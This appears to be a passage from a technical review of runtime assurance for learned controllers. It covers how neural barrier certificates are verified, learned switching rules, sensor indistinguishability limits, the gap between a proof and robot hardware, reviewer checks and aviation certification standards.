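A stored plan also can't react to what happens while the plant follows it. If a robot's position is uncertain by 0.1 units and its velocity by 0.1 units per second, the position uncertainty grows to 0.46 units by the end of a 3.6-second plan. A backup that kept measuring and correcting would limit this growth. But the module would then have to predict how the learned backup responds to every possible measurement, which requires verifying a neural network.

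### Training a certificate and checking it

A neural certificate is a network that takes the plant's state and returns the value of a barrier or Lyapunov function. To train a barrier certificate *h*, a program samples many states and adds a penalty where *h* is zero or more in an unsafe state, is negative in a starting state, or falls too fast under the backup. For a Lyapunov function, it adds a penalty where the function is not positive or does not decrease. The program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total penalty, called the loss.

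A loss of zero shows only that the conditions hold at the sampled states. Suppose a small network for the braking car computes *h* = *d* − *s*(*v*), where

*s*(*v*) = ReLU(*v* − 2.5) + ReLU(*v* − 7.5) + ReLU(*v* − 12.5) + ReLU(*v* − 17.5)

and ReLU(*x*) is *x* when *x* is positive and zero otherwise. If training samples the speeds 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres per second, the loss is exactly zero. At each of these speeds, *s* equals the true stopping distance, and *h* does not fall under full braking. But at 7.5 metres per second, *s* is 5 metres, while the car needs 5.625. The certificate approves a gap of 5 metres, from which the car hits the wall at 2.5 metres per second. A larger network that fitted samples at every metre per second in the same way would still allow an impact at half a metre per second.

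To find such errors, a verifier has to examine every speed between the samples. Bound propagation does this by passing whole ranges of values through the network. Under full braking, *h* changes at a rate of −*v* + 5*s*′(*v*), which must never be negative. For speeds from 5 to 10 metres per second, the second ReLU may be on or off, so the slope *s*′ is either 1 or 2. Bound propagation therefore shows only that the rate is between −5 and 5, which doesn't prove that it is never negative.

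Branch-and-bound then divides the problem into smaller ones. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes doing this by splitting the range of inputs or by fixing an uncertain neuron as on or off. If the second ReLU is on, the speed is at least 7.5, the slope is 2 and the rate lies between 0 and 2.5, so this part passes. If it is off, the slope is 1 and the rate lies between −2.5 and 0. A speed of 7 gives a rate of −2, which refutes the certificate.

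Fixing a neuron helps only if the verifier also applies the restriction this places on the input. If it treats the ReLU as off but still allows speeds up to 10, the lower limit stays at −5. The β-CROWN method uses Lagrange multipliers to include these restrictions in its bounds. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies bound propagation to control barrier functions. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial for control engineers on a verifier that uses this technique.

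Changing the four thresholds in the car's network to 0, 5, 10 and 15 makes the certificate valid for all speeds up to 20 metres per second. But the certificate then requires a gap of 15 metres at 10 metres per second, when the car needs only 10. A network with twenty neurons, one for each metre per second, would require 11 metres at that speed. A larger network can therefore approve more of the recoverable set, but the verifier has more cases to check.

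The slope of a ReLU certificate changes abruptly wherever a neuron turns on or off, which further complicates verification. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for such a certificate to be valid, and an algorithm that can verify or refute the certificate.

For smooth networks, *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) instead limits how sharply the certificate can curve, and uses that limit to bound its values throughout the regions between sample points. The method establishes each condition to a chosen accuracy, except on an excluded set. For a Lyapunov function, this set usually has to include a small region around the equilibrium, where the function's rate of decrease shrinks to zero and leaves no numerical margin. The designer has to cover that region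 with a separate argument, such as a linear approximation with a bound on its error.

### How large a network verification can handle

In the worst case, each neuron that could be either on or off over the input range doubles the number of cases the verifier must check. Twenty such neurons give about a million cases, and fifty give about a quadrillion. Network size is therefore only a rough guide to difficulty. Over a small range of inputs, most neurons stay on or stay off, so the verifier can finish quickly. But with more state variables, it takes many more small ranges to cover the state space.

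The main competition for these tools tests properties of the network alone, such as whether its output stays within limits for a given range of inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the next round, which again compared the tools' speed and the size of problem they could handle.

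Passing such a test does not make a network a safe backup. Mehmood and colleagues point out that the properties researchers have proved about the ACAS Xu networks in isolation do not imply that the aircraft will avoid each other. A closed-loop proof must also follow each command through the plant's equations and back into the network, and the over-approximation can grow on every pass.

A separate competition covers closed-loop problems. In the 2025 round, five tools attempted 12 benchmarks (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, 2025), and the competition continued in 2026 (*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). Rounds before 2025 included a quadrotor and an aeroplane, each with 12 state variables, controlled by networks with a few hundred neurons. By comparison, the networks that Miller and colleagues trained to make switching decisions had 1,024 or 2,048 hidden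 neurons, in simulations with up to 30 degrees of freedom.

A certificate avoids the repeated passes because the verifier only checks how *h* changes from each state at one instant or over one step. But the verifier must check every state in the region and, if the backup is also a network, bound both networks together. For a large backup, checking individual plans as Black-Box Simplex does is usually more practical if the module has a good model and enough computing time.

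### Learned switching rules

Some designers train a network or a table to make the switching decision, because ordinary switching conditions can be slow to compute and often trigger the switch too early. The guarantees such a rule provides depend on far more than its performance in training.

*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues, 2019) used Q-learning, which builds a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each state. A small remote-controlled car had two steering controllers, a neural network and a program that detected the lines at the edges of the track. The learned rule chose the car's speed and the weight of each controller in a blended steering command. The reward was the car's speed when the program detected both lines and half that when it detected one. The car received a large penalty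 when the program detected neither line.

At the highest speed, 0.65 metres per second, the car left the track 8 times on bends in ten laps with the neural network alone, 10 times with the line-detection program and 3 times with the learned blend. The rule gave the neural network 95 per cent of the weight on straight sections and 80 per cent on bends.

The design does not guarantee safety, and Ramakrishna and colleagues restrict it to systems that can tolerate occasional violations. The intended safe controller was unreliable on bends above 0.35 metres per second, and its line detection was correct in only 89.6 per cent of 3,000 test images. The reward came from the same line detection, so a detection error could also train the rule to make a bad choice.

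Because training was incomplete, the car also sometimes left the track when it reached a state that the table did not cover. Five training runs of 1,000 steps each fixed this on that track. The table has about 256,000 combinations of state and action, counting the steering values as the paper tabulates them, so these runs could have tried at most 2 per cent of them. The car probably never meets most of the untried combinations on this track, but it might on a new one.

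Miller and colleagues do prove a safety theorem for a learned rule. Their method gives a reward for desirable behaviour, such as using the primary, and a very large penalty for reaching an unsafe state. For a deterministic plant with *n* states, the penalty is

*r*_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

where *r*_max is the largest reward for one step and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. All the rewards in a run add up to at most *r*_max/(1 − γ). If the rule depends only on the current state, the plant either reaches an unsafe state in fewer than *n* steps or repeats a safe cycle forever. A penalty within *n* steps outweighs every possible reward, even after discounting, so an unsafe run always has a negative total.

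If the best achievable total is zero or more, a rule that achieves it is therefore safe, and no other safe rule has a higher total. If the best total is negative, no safe rule exists. The proof also shows that any rule of this kind with a total of zero or more is safe, even if it is not the best. But the total must be exact, and it covers only runs from the model's single starting state.

The theorem is hard to apply because the penalty grows so quickly with the number of states. With γ at 0.995, as in the experiments, a plant with two variables of 100 values each has 10,000 states and needs a penalty about 10²⁴ times the one-step reward. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so the reward would be lost to rounding when added to the penalty. Miller and colleagues instead replaced *n* with the length of a training episode, 150 or 400 steps, which reduces the penalty to about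 424 or 1,485 times the one-step reward. With this penalty, the argument rules out violations only within that many steps. They also trained the rule with proximal policy optimisation, which is not guaranteed to find the best rule or calculate its exact total.

The evidence for the trained networks therefore comes from tests. The next table shows the share of time the primary was in control over 100 random scenarios for each task. Neither method had a safety violation, but 100 runs without a violation are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 per cent.

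| Task | Learned rule | Reachability-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Following a vehicle | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| Following with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Following an aircraft among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four followers | 46.8% | 53.8% |

In the aircraft task, the learned rule took 3 to 4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 178 to 193 milliseconds for the reachability-based rule. The reachability-based rule was not proven safe either. Except in the cruise control task, it tested whether the plant would stay in the safe set, not the recoverable set.

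A learned rule can also allow more primary control by relying on what the primary will do. Miller and colleagues describe a state from which the backup would cause an accident but the primary would return the plant to safety. A rule based on the recoverable set keeps the plant out of this state, while the optimal rule lets the plant enter it and the primary bring it back. This works until engineers retrain the primary, so the proof loses the independence from the primary that Wan and colleagues call separation.

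A designer can combine the two methods by using the learned rule only where the ordinary switching condition already permits primary control. The learned rule can then switch to the backup earlier, for smoother driving or better progress, but it cannot keep the primary in control longer than the proof allows. An untested network can be used safely this way, because switching to the backup from a recoverable state is always safe.

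### When two states look the same to the sensors

All these checks need to know which state the plant is in. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on what any decision module can achieve when two states produce similar sensor data. Suppose a command is recoverable from state *x* but not from state *x*′. Then

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

The risk ᾱ is an upper limit on the probability that the module certifies any unrecoverable command when the true state is *x*′. The refusal rate β is how often the module may refuse the command when the true state is *x*, where the command would be safe. The distinguishability δ is the largest difference between the two states in the probability of any pattern in the module's data. It is 0 if data from the two states look exactly alike and 1 if they always differ.

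The proof starts from state *x*′, where the module can admit the command with probability at most ᾱ. The module's decision depends only on its data, so changing the state to *x* can raise that probability by at most δ. The module therefore admits the command in state *x* with probability at most ᾱ + δ. If the distinguishability δ is 0.2 and the risk ᾱ is 0.01, this bound is 0.21, so the module must refuse the command at least 79 per cent of the time in state *x*, where the command is safe.

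At 10 metres per second, with a check every tenth of a second, the car can recover from full acceleration until the next check if the gap is 12 metres, but not if it is 11. With a single reading from a sensor whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 2 metres, the distinguishability of these gaps is 0.2. Averaging 16 readings with independent errors raises it to about 0.69, so the module could admit the command up to 70 per cent of the time at the same risk.

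More readings do not help if the sensor has a constant unknown offset, or if something blocks its view. If a parked lorry completely hides the space where a pedestrian may be standing, the distinguishability is zero however many pictures the camera takes. A module that lets the car drive on in 99 per cent of cases when the space is empty will also let it drive on in at least 99 per cent of cases when someone is there.

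The theorem does not rule out safe operation with imperfect sensors. Engineers can sometimes exclude the dangerous state at design time. If a fence prevents anyone from standing behind the lorry, the module does not have to consider that case. Past measurements can also exclude states, because the car's maximum speed limits how far it can have travelled since the last reliable reading.

Otherwise, the module can accept a command only if it is recoverable from every state the module cannot exclude. For example, if the gap may be 11 or 12 metres, the module can accept holding speed until the next check, because that is recoverable from either gap. Mehmood and colleagues' zonotope check similarly accepts a whole plan only if it is safe from every possible starting state.

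If no command from the primary passes, the backup has to take over, and it must be safe from every state that remains possible. If the car might be only 9 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, full braking may already be too late, so the module should have switched while every possible gap was still recoverable. Better sensors narrow the range of possible gaps and give the primary more freedom. Wan and colleagues note that a designer who deliberately accepts some risk has further options.

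### Learned perception and changing controllers

A perception network estimates the plant's state from camera images or other complicated data, and the module needs a region around each estimate that contains the true state. Engineers can't prove a bound on the network's error for every possible image, because nobody has a formal description of which images correspond to a given state, such as being 11 metres from a wall, that covers every kind of wall, light and weather. They therefore usually estimate the region's size from recorded data.

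The region must cover all the state variables together. Wan and colleagues point out that if each of 13 variables lies within its own interval 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, all 13 do so only 51 per cent of the time. The guarantee must also last for the whole journey, and separate risks at each check add up quickly. A confidence sequence provides regions that, with a stated probability, all contain the true state throughout the journey, so the safety calculation counts the risk of a region missing the true state only once.

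Conformal prediction, a popular statistical method, sets the size of the region from errors in earlier runs. For example, if 98 per cent of the recorded errors were below 30 centimetres, a new error will stay below 30 centimetres with about the same probability if the new conditions resemble the old ones. A new controller can violate this assumption by taking the plant into different states, even if the camera and the perception network stay the same.

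Suppose the car's perception network is accurate to 30 centimetres below 8 metres per second but may overstate the gap by 1.5 metres at higher speeds. The old primary exceeded 8 metres per second only 2 per cent of the time, so an allowance of 30 centimetres covered at least 98 per cent of the data. A new primary exceeds that speed 40 per cent of the time, and the same allowance may now cover only 60 per cent. At 10 metres per second, the network estimates the gap at 11.8 metres when it is actually 10.3. The module subtracts 30 centimetres to get 11.5 metres and permits full acceleration, which requires only 11.41. Even if the backup brakes at the next check, the car hits the wall at 3.3 metres per second.

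Wan and colleagues therefore warn that conformal regions calibrated on one controller's journeys do not by themselves support a guarantee for every controller. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse when overestimated gaps let the primary controller drive faster, because training can then favour behaviour that leads to such overestimates.

Engineers can recalibrate the region for each new primary, but the safety case then depends on the primary again. They can also calibrate it separately for different speeds, weather and distances, or apply the largest error to all of them, but this helps only if they have identified every condition that matters. If the sensor has a known maximum error, they can compute the set of possible states from its readings and the plant's motion, whichever controller is in charge. Statistical methods that rely only on the sensor noise can also remain valid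 when the controller changes, but Wan and colleagues note that applying them to a moving plant's hidden state requires further assumptions.

A learned model of the surroundings, or world model, can also discard information that the sensors collected. It compresses past observations into an internal state and predicts the result of each action. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, give the hypothetical example of a robot whose internal state loses the position of a hidden obstacle, so the model predicts a clear path. They note that two histories may lead to the same predicted reward but differ in something that determines which action is safe. If the decision module receives only the compressed state, it can't distinguish these histories, even if the raw images would show the difference.

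Accurate average predictions don't solve this problem. Wang and colleagues report that a planner searching for good actions may favour those whose results the model predicts too optimistically. A world model would be especially risky as the plant model in Black-Box Simplex, because the primary and the backup could keep proposing plans until an error in the model let an unsafe one pass. For the braking car, an independent distance sensor with a known maximum error, connected directly to the decision module, would avoid this problem. A machine that has to recognise pedestrians may have no sensor this simple available, and its safety case then has to include the perception network's error.

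## Checking the proof against the deployed system

A machine with good sensors can still enter states that a valid proof rules out, because the proof is about a model and no machine matches its model exactly. In a well-documented case of this, Jäger and colleagues tested the same switching rules in a simulation of the model's equations, in a more realistic simulator and on a wheeled robot.

### A robot beyond its proven limits

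Under the model's equations, the decision module had to predict only one 0.05-second step ahead to keep the robot within 1 metre of its path. Those equations assume that the robot instantly adopts the speed and turning rate the controller commands. A real robot needs time to change its motion, and its wheels slip. Jäger and colleagues added wheel slip and sensor noise in the Gazebo simulator. They then drove the real robot round circles with radii of 5, 2 and 1.1 metres and injected faults at random moments. The hardware results in the table combine runs with each backup alone and runs with both. The Gazebo results are for the largest circle only, with one backup at a time.

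| Look-ahead | Largest deviation in Gazebo | Largest deviation on hardware | Interventions on hardware | Violations on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

With a one-step look-ahead, the largest deviation on hardware was between 5.4 and 11.4 metres, depending on the circle and the backup. The deviations could grow this large because the certified region ends 1 metre from the path, and beyond that the proof does not show that the backup can bring the robot back.

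With ten steps, each backup used alone kept the robot within the limit in all 86 interventions. When the module could also switch between the two backups, the robot broke the limit in 2 of 27 interventions on the largest circle and 1 of 8 on the smallest. Jäger and colleagues found that these violations occurred when the module switched directly to the faster backup during a recovery.

They do not explain why, but their algorithm suggests a likely cause. Before changing backups, the module predicts the robot's state at the end of the look-ahead and tests whether the faster backup could recover the robot from there. If so, the faster backup takes over at the next step. With a one-step look-ahead, the module tests the state in which the takeover happens. With ten steps, it tests a state half a second away, when the robot should be closer to the path, but the faster backup takes over after only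 0.05 seconds. At that point, the robot may still be outside the faster backup's certified region.

A longer look-ahead therefore makes the switch away from the primary more cautious but the switch between backups less cautious. The module could avoid this by using a separate, shorter look-ahead for switching between backups. A look-ahead of fifteen steps also removed the violations in these trials, probably because the module took control from the primary so early that the robot was never far from its path.

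### A margin from trials, not from a proof

Jäger and colleagues chose the look-ahead by testing which of five values kept the robot within the limit. Simulations in Gazebo suggested ten steps, but on the hardware ten were too few when the module could change backups. No theorem relates the number of steps to wheel slip or motor delay. A longer prediction gives the backup more room, but it uses the same inaccurate equations as a shorter one.

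A margin that works in every trial can fail when conditions change. Suppose the proof for the braking car assumes braking at 5 metres per second squared, but the brakes achieve only 4. The car can accelerate at 2, and the module checks every tenth of a second. After a collision in a test at 10 metres per second, the engineers extend the look-ahead from one period to three. The module now requires a gap of 14.33 metres, and the car never needs more than 14.02, so all further tests at that speed succeed. But at 20 metres per second the module requires only 48.5 metres and the car may need 53, so it can hit the wall at 6 metres per second.

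Seventy interventions without a violation are also too few to rule out a true violation rate of about 4 per cent, even if the interventions were independent.

To replace the tuned margin with a proved one, engineers would have to add limits on slip, motor delay and acceleration to the model and recompute the certified region. Jäger and colleagues propose this as future work. With their method, adding the robot's actual speed and turning rate as state variables would increase the computation time for one backup controller from 100 minutes to about ten weeks at the same resolution.

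For their final test, Jäger and colleagues used a look-ahead of twelve steps, a value they had not tried on the circles. The primary was a neural network trained on recordings of a person driving the robot. The robot followed an urban test track three times and stayed within 41 centimetres of the path. Apart from activations at the start and end of the track, the backups intervened only three times, for about a second at most. The result shows that the module rarely interferes with a competent primary, but three short interventions are little evidence about recoveries.

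### Measured delays and missed deadlines

The decision module's worst delay on the robot was 4.13 milliseconds in a control period of 50, but this is only the longest observed in 81,749 cycles, or about 68 minutes of operation. It is more than 100 standard deviations above the average of 0.028 milliseconds, so ordinary variation in the calculation probably did not cause it. An interrupt or another program may have occupied the processor, and the same cause could produce a longer delay another time. Even if delays were independent, observing no overruns in this many cycles would be compatible with an average of one overrun every 23 minutes.

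A real bound requires two analyses. One finds the longest time the program could take on that processor for any input. The other shows that the module gets the processor soon enough even when every other task needs it at the same moment. Jäger and colleagues call their measurements preliminary and recommend a formal analysis of timing and scheduling. Their figures also exclude sensor delay before the decision and motor delay after it.

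Late backup processes caused all 34 crashes in the drone simulations of Desai and colleagues. If these crashes are separate from the 109 successful recoveries, about one emergency in four ended in a crash.

A sample program in the paper runs the decision module every 150 milliseconds and the backup every 60. With these periods, the switching test leaves the backup at least 150 milliseconds after a switch, enough time to run twice. If the simulations used the same periods, the backup was probably delayed long enough to miss at least two runs in a row before each crash.

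This problem is not visible in the performance figures. The primary controllers were in control more than 96 per cent of the time. One flight between four points took 10 seconds with the unsafe primary alone, 14 seconds with the full system and 24 seconds with the backup alone. Desai and colleagues also ran the software on a real quadcopter, but the crash count comes from simulation with fixed, known obstacles and no wind.

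SOTER also includes a tool that tests the system under the possible orders in which its processes can run. The tool could not have found this fault because it explores only schedules that satisfy the framework's timing assumptions. Desai and colleagues left it to future work to run the generated code on a real-time operating system.

### Six checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can look for mismatches between the proof and the deployed system by examining recorded data and by injecting faults. The reviewer checks the model first because engineers calculate every later margin from it.

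**Model error.** At each check, the system should record the state it predicts for one period later and compare it with the state the sensors then measure. The proof does not describe the machine if the difference exceeds the disturbance the proof allows. A smaller difference that is always in the same direction is an early warning. The reviewer should make this comparison while the backup is in control, because the proof relies on the backup's behaviour. For the car, the spare distance should stay constant under full braking. If it shrinks by a metre per second at a speed of 10 metres per second, the brakes are slowing the car at only 4.5 metres per second squared instead of 5. Desai and colleagues describe ModelPlex, a method that generates monitors to check during operation whether a system complies with its verified model.

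The reviewer should also compare the settings used in each test. Jäger and colleagues estimated the path's curvature from 5 waypoints on either side of the robot in the idealised simulation, but from 30 in Gazebo and on the hardware. The wider window filters out noise, but it can underestimate the curvature of a sharp bend and lead the module to use the wrong certified region.

**Sensing delay.** The next check is how old a measurement is when the resulting command reaches the motors or brakes. In Gazebo, the robot received its satellite position once a second but made twenty decisions in that time. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, it could travel further between two position updates than the safety limit allows it to stray, so it depended on other sensors to estimate its position in between. For the car, a distance reading that is a tenth of a second old overstates the gap by a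 metre at 10 metres per second. The module could then let the primary accelerate when it should not, and the car could hit the wall at about 3.2 metres per second. A position estimate that jumps forward whenever a new reading arrives is a sign of this fault.

**Computation deadlines.** Reviewers should measure the time from the measurement that fails the switching test to the backup's first command at the actuators, with the processor as busy as it could ever be in operation. Any time longer than the proof allows is a failure, even if the machine stayed safe during the test. In SOTER's logs, such a failure would appear as a decision to switch with no backup command soon after it.

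A single fault may disable both the primary and its protection. Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, recommend that conditions that make the monitored system fail should not also disable the monitor or the backup. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of small drones in which the assurance software ran independently of the unassured autopilot. In SOTER, by contrast, one shared data structure determines which controllers' commands take effect. If a bug elsewhere in the program overwrote this structure, the primary's commands might still take effect after the module had switched to the backup.

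Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) say in *GURU*, a company's paper about its own system, that software faults shared by identical copies are the main concern of this kind in nuclear plants. They say the established defence is to use different designs.

To test for shared faults, the reviewer can crash the primary, cut its power or make it use up memory. If the decision module then slows down, stops or loses its inputs, the two are not independent. Shared sensors need a separate test. If the car measures its speed from its wheels and full braking on ice locks them, the measured speed drops to zero while the car is still sliding, so the module may return control to the primary. The fault that Jäger and colleagues describe reverses the primary's steering and leaves the backup intact, so it cannot reveal this kind of problem.

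**Controller memory.** At each takeover, the reviewer should compare the backup's first command with that of a fresh copy started correctly in the same state. A difference, or a sudden jump that the proof does not allow for, means the backup probably started from outdated values. The decision module also has memory. In the algorithm of Jäger and colleagues, it stores the last backup that passed the test and uses it when the next test fails. The algorithm does not specify which backup should take over if the first test of a run fails.

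**Generated code.** The deployed program must match the design in the proof. The reviewer can run recorded states, especially those near the switching boundary, through both the proved switching condition and the deployed program. If the results differ for any state, the program does not match the design. Brat and Pai recommend that developers be able to trace every requirement to the monitor's code and every part of that code back to a requirement. They also list floating-point overflow among the faults to exclude, and a proof about exact real numbers would not reveal it.

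Some differences between the proof and the deployed system are visible in the design. Jäger and colleagues' theory assumes that the backup adjusts its command continuously, but their software holds each command for 0.05 seconds. The robot had only 1.8 centimetres to spare in the idealised simulations, so the proof must allow for even this small difference. SOTER's compiler checks that each module is well formed before it generates C code, but it does not check when the operating system runs that code.

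### What certification practice asks for

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) is a consensus standard for runtime assurance in aircraft, written with unmanned aircraft in mind. It is still current in 2026. It defines an architecture with an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function, which corresponds to the backup controller. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include staff of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Boeing, explain the reasoning behind the revision.

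Developers derive requirements from the standard, add them to the specification of the larger system, and then verify and validate them. According to ASTM's description, they may use "acceptable engineering practices" for verification and validation; the description does not mention a formal proof. A safety assessment determines how much assurance each component needs. According to Brat and Pai, the standard also requires that the recovery function be available when the switch selects it, and that transitions deal adequately with timing, delays and stability. However, it does not cover the integration of hardware and software, which is the subject of several of the six checks. Developers have to consider this integration separately.

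Brat and Pai's own recommendations come closer to a proof of the pair because they cover the main parts of a joint safety claim. Developers must verify that the backup is correct and safe from any viable state in which the monitor may invoke it. The monitor must detect an approaching violation early enough and work safely with both the primary and the backup. But developers need to express the safety properties in a formal logic only "if possible", and the applicant and the regulator choose the technique. The recommendations are not binding, since NASA published them as preliminary advice for regulators and standards bodies.

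The two documents differ on how much assurance the primary controller needs. ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative to conventional assurance during design, which lets developers use software that they could not certify in the usual way and update it more easily. Brat and Pai say developers must still meet their ordinary obligations for the primary, as a further layer of defence. The safety theorems support ASTM's position as long as their assumptions hold, but SOTER's crashes support Brat and Pai's, because a better primary would have needed fewer of the handovers that failed.

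US military aircraft have separate airworthiness criteria, set out in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) applies assurance arguments to a neural controller under these criteria. An assurance argument sets out step by step why the evidence supports a safety claim. According to the paper, neural controllers can be difficult or impossible to certify under the handbook because they are complex and may keep learning in operation. The paper's design uses a safety filter instead of switching between two controllers, so the argument does not cover a Simplex pair. The paper is research and does not constitute official approval. An earlier study by some of the same authors, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), used hazard analysis to identify the safety constraints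 that a neural controller with runtime assurance needs.

Grosvenor and colleagues stress that civil aviation has no single certification regime for learned components. They list concept papers and roadmaps from regulators, and a joint process standard that the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still developing. Developers also have to apply existing software standards to the monitor. *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility* (2024) examines what DO-178, the main aviation software standard, implies for runtime monitors.

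None of these documents, as described here, requires a formal proof of the switched pair for approval. But a proof can supply numbers that the guidance doesn't specify. For an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a permitted area, Slagel and colleagues calculate how wide the outer zone must be for the backup to turn the aircraft back. The width includes the distance the aircraft can fly between checks. If it can fly at up to 20 metres per second in each of two perpendicular directions, half a second between checks accounts for 14 metres. If a reviewer finds a full second between checks in the flight records, the zone must be 14 metres wider.
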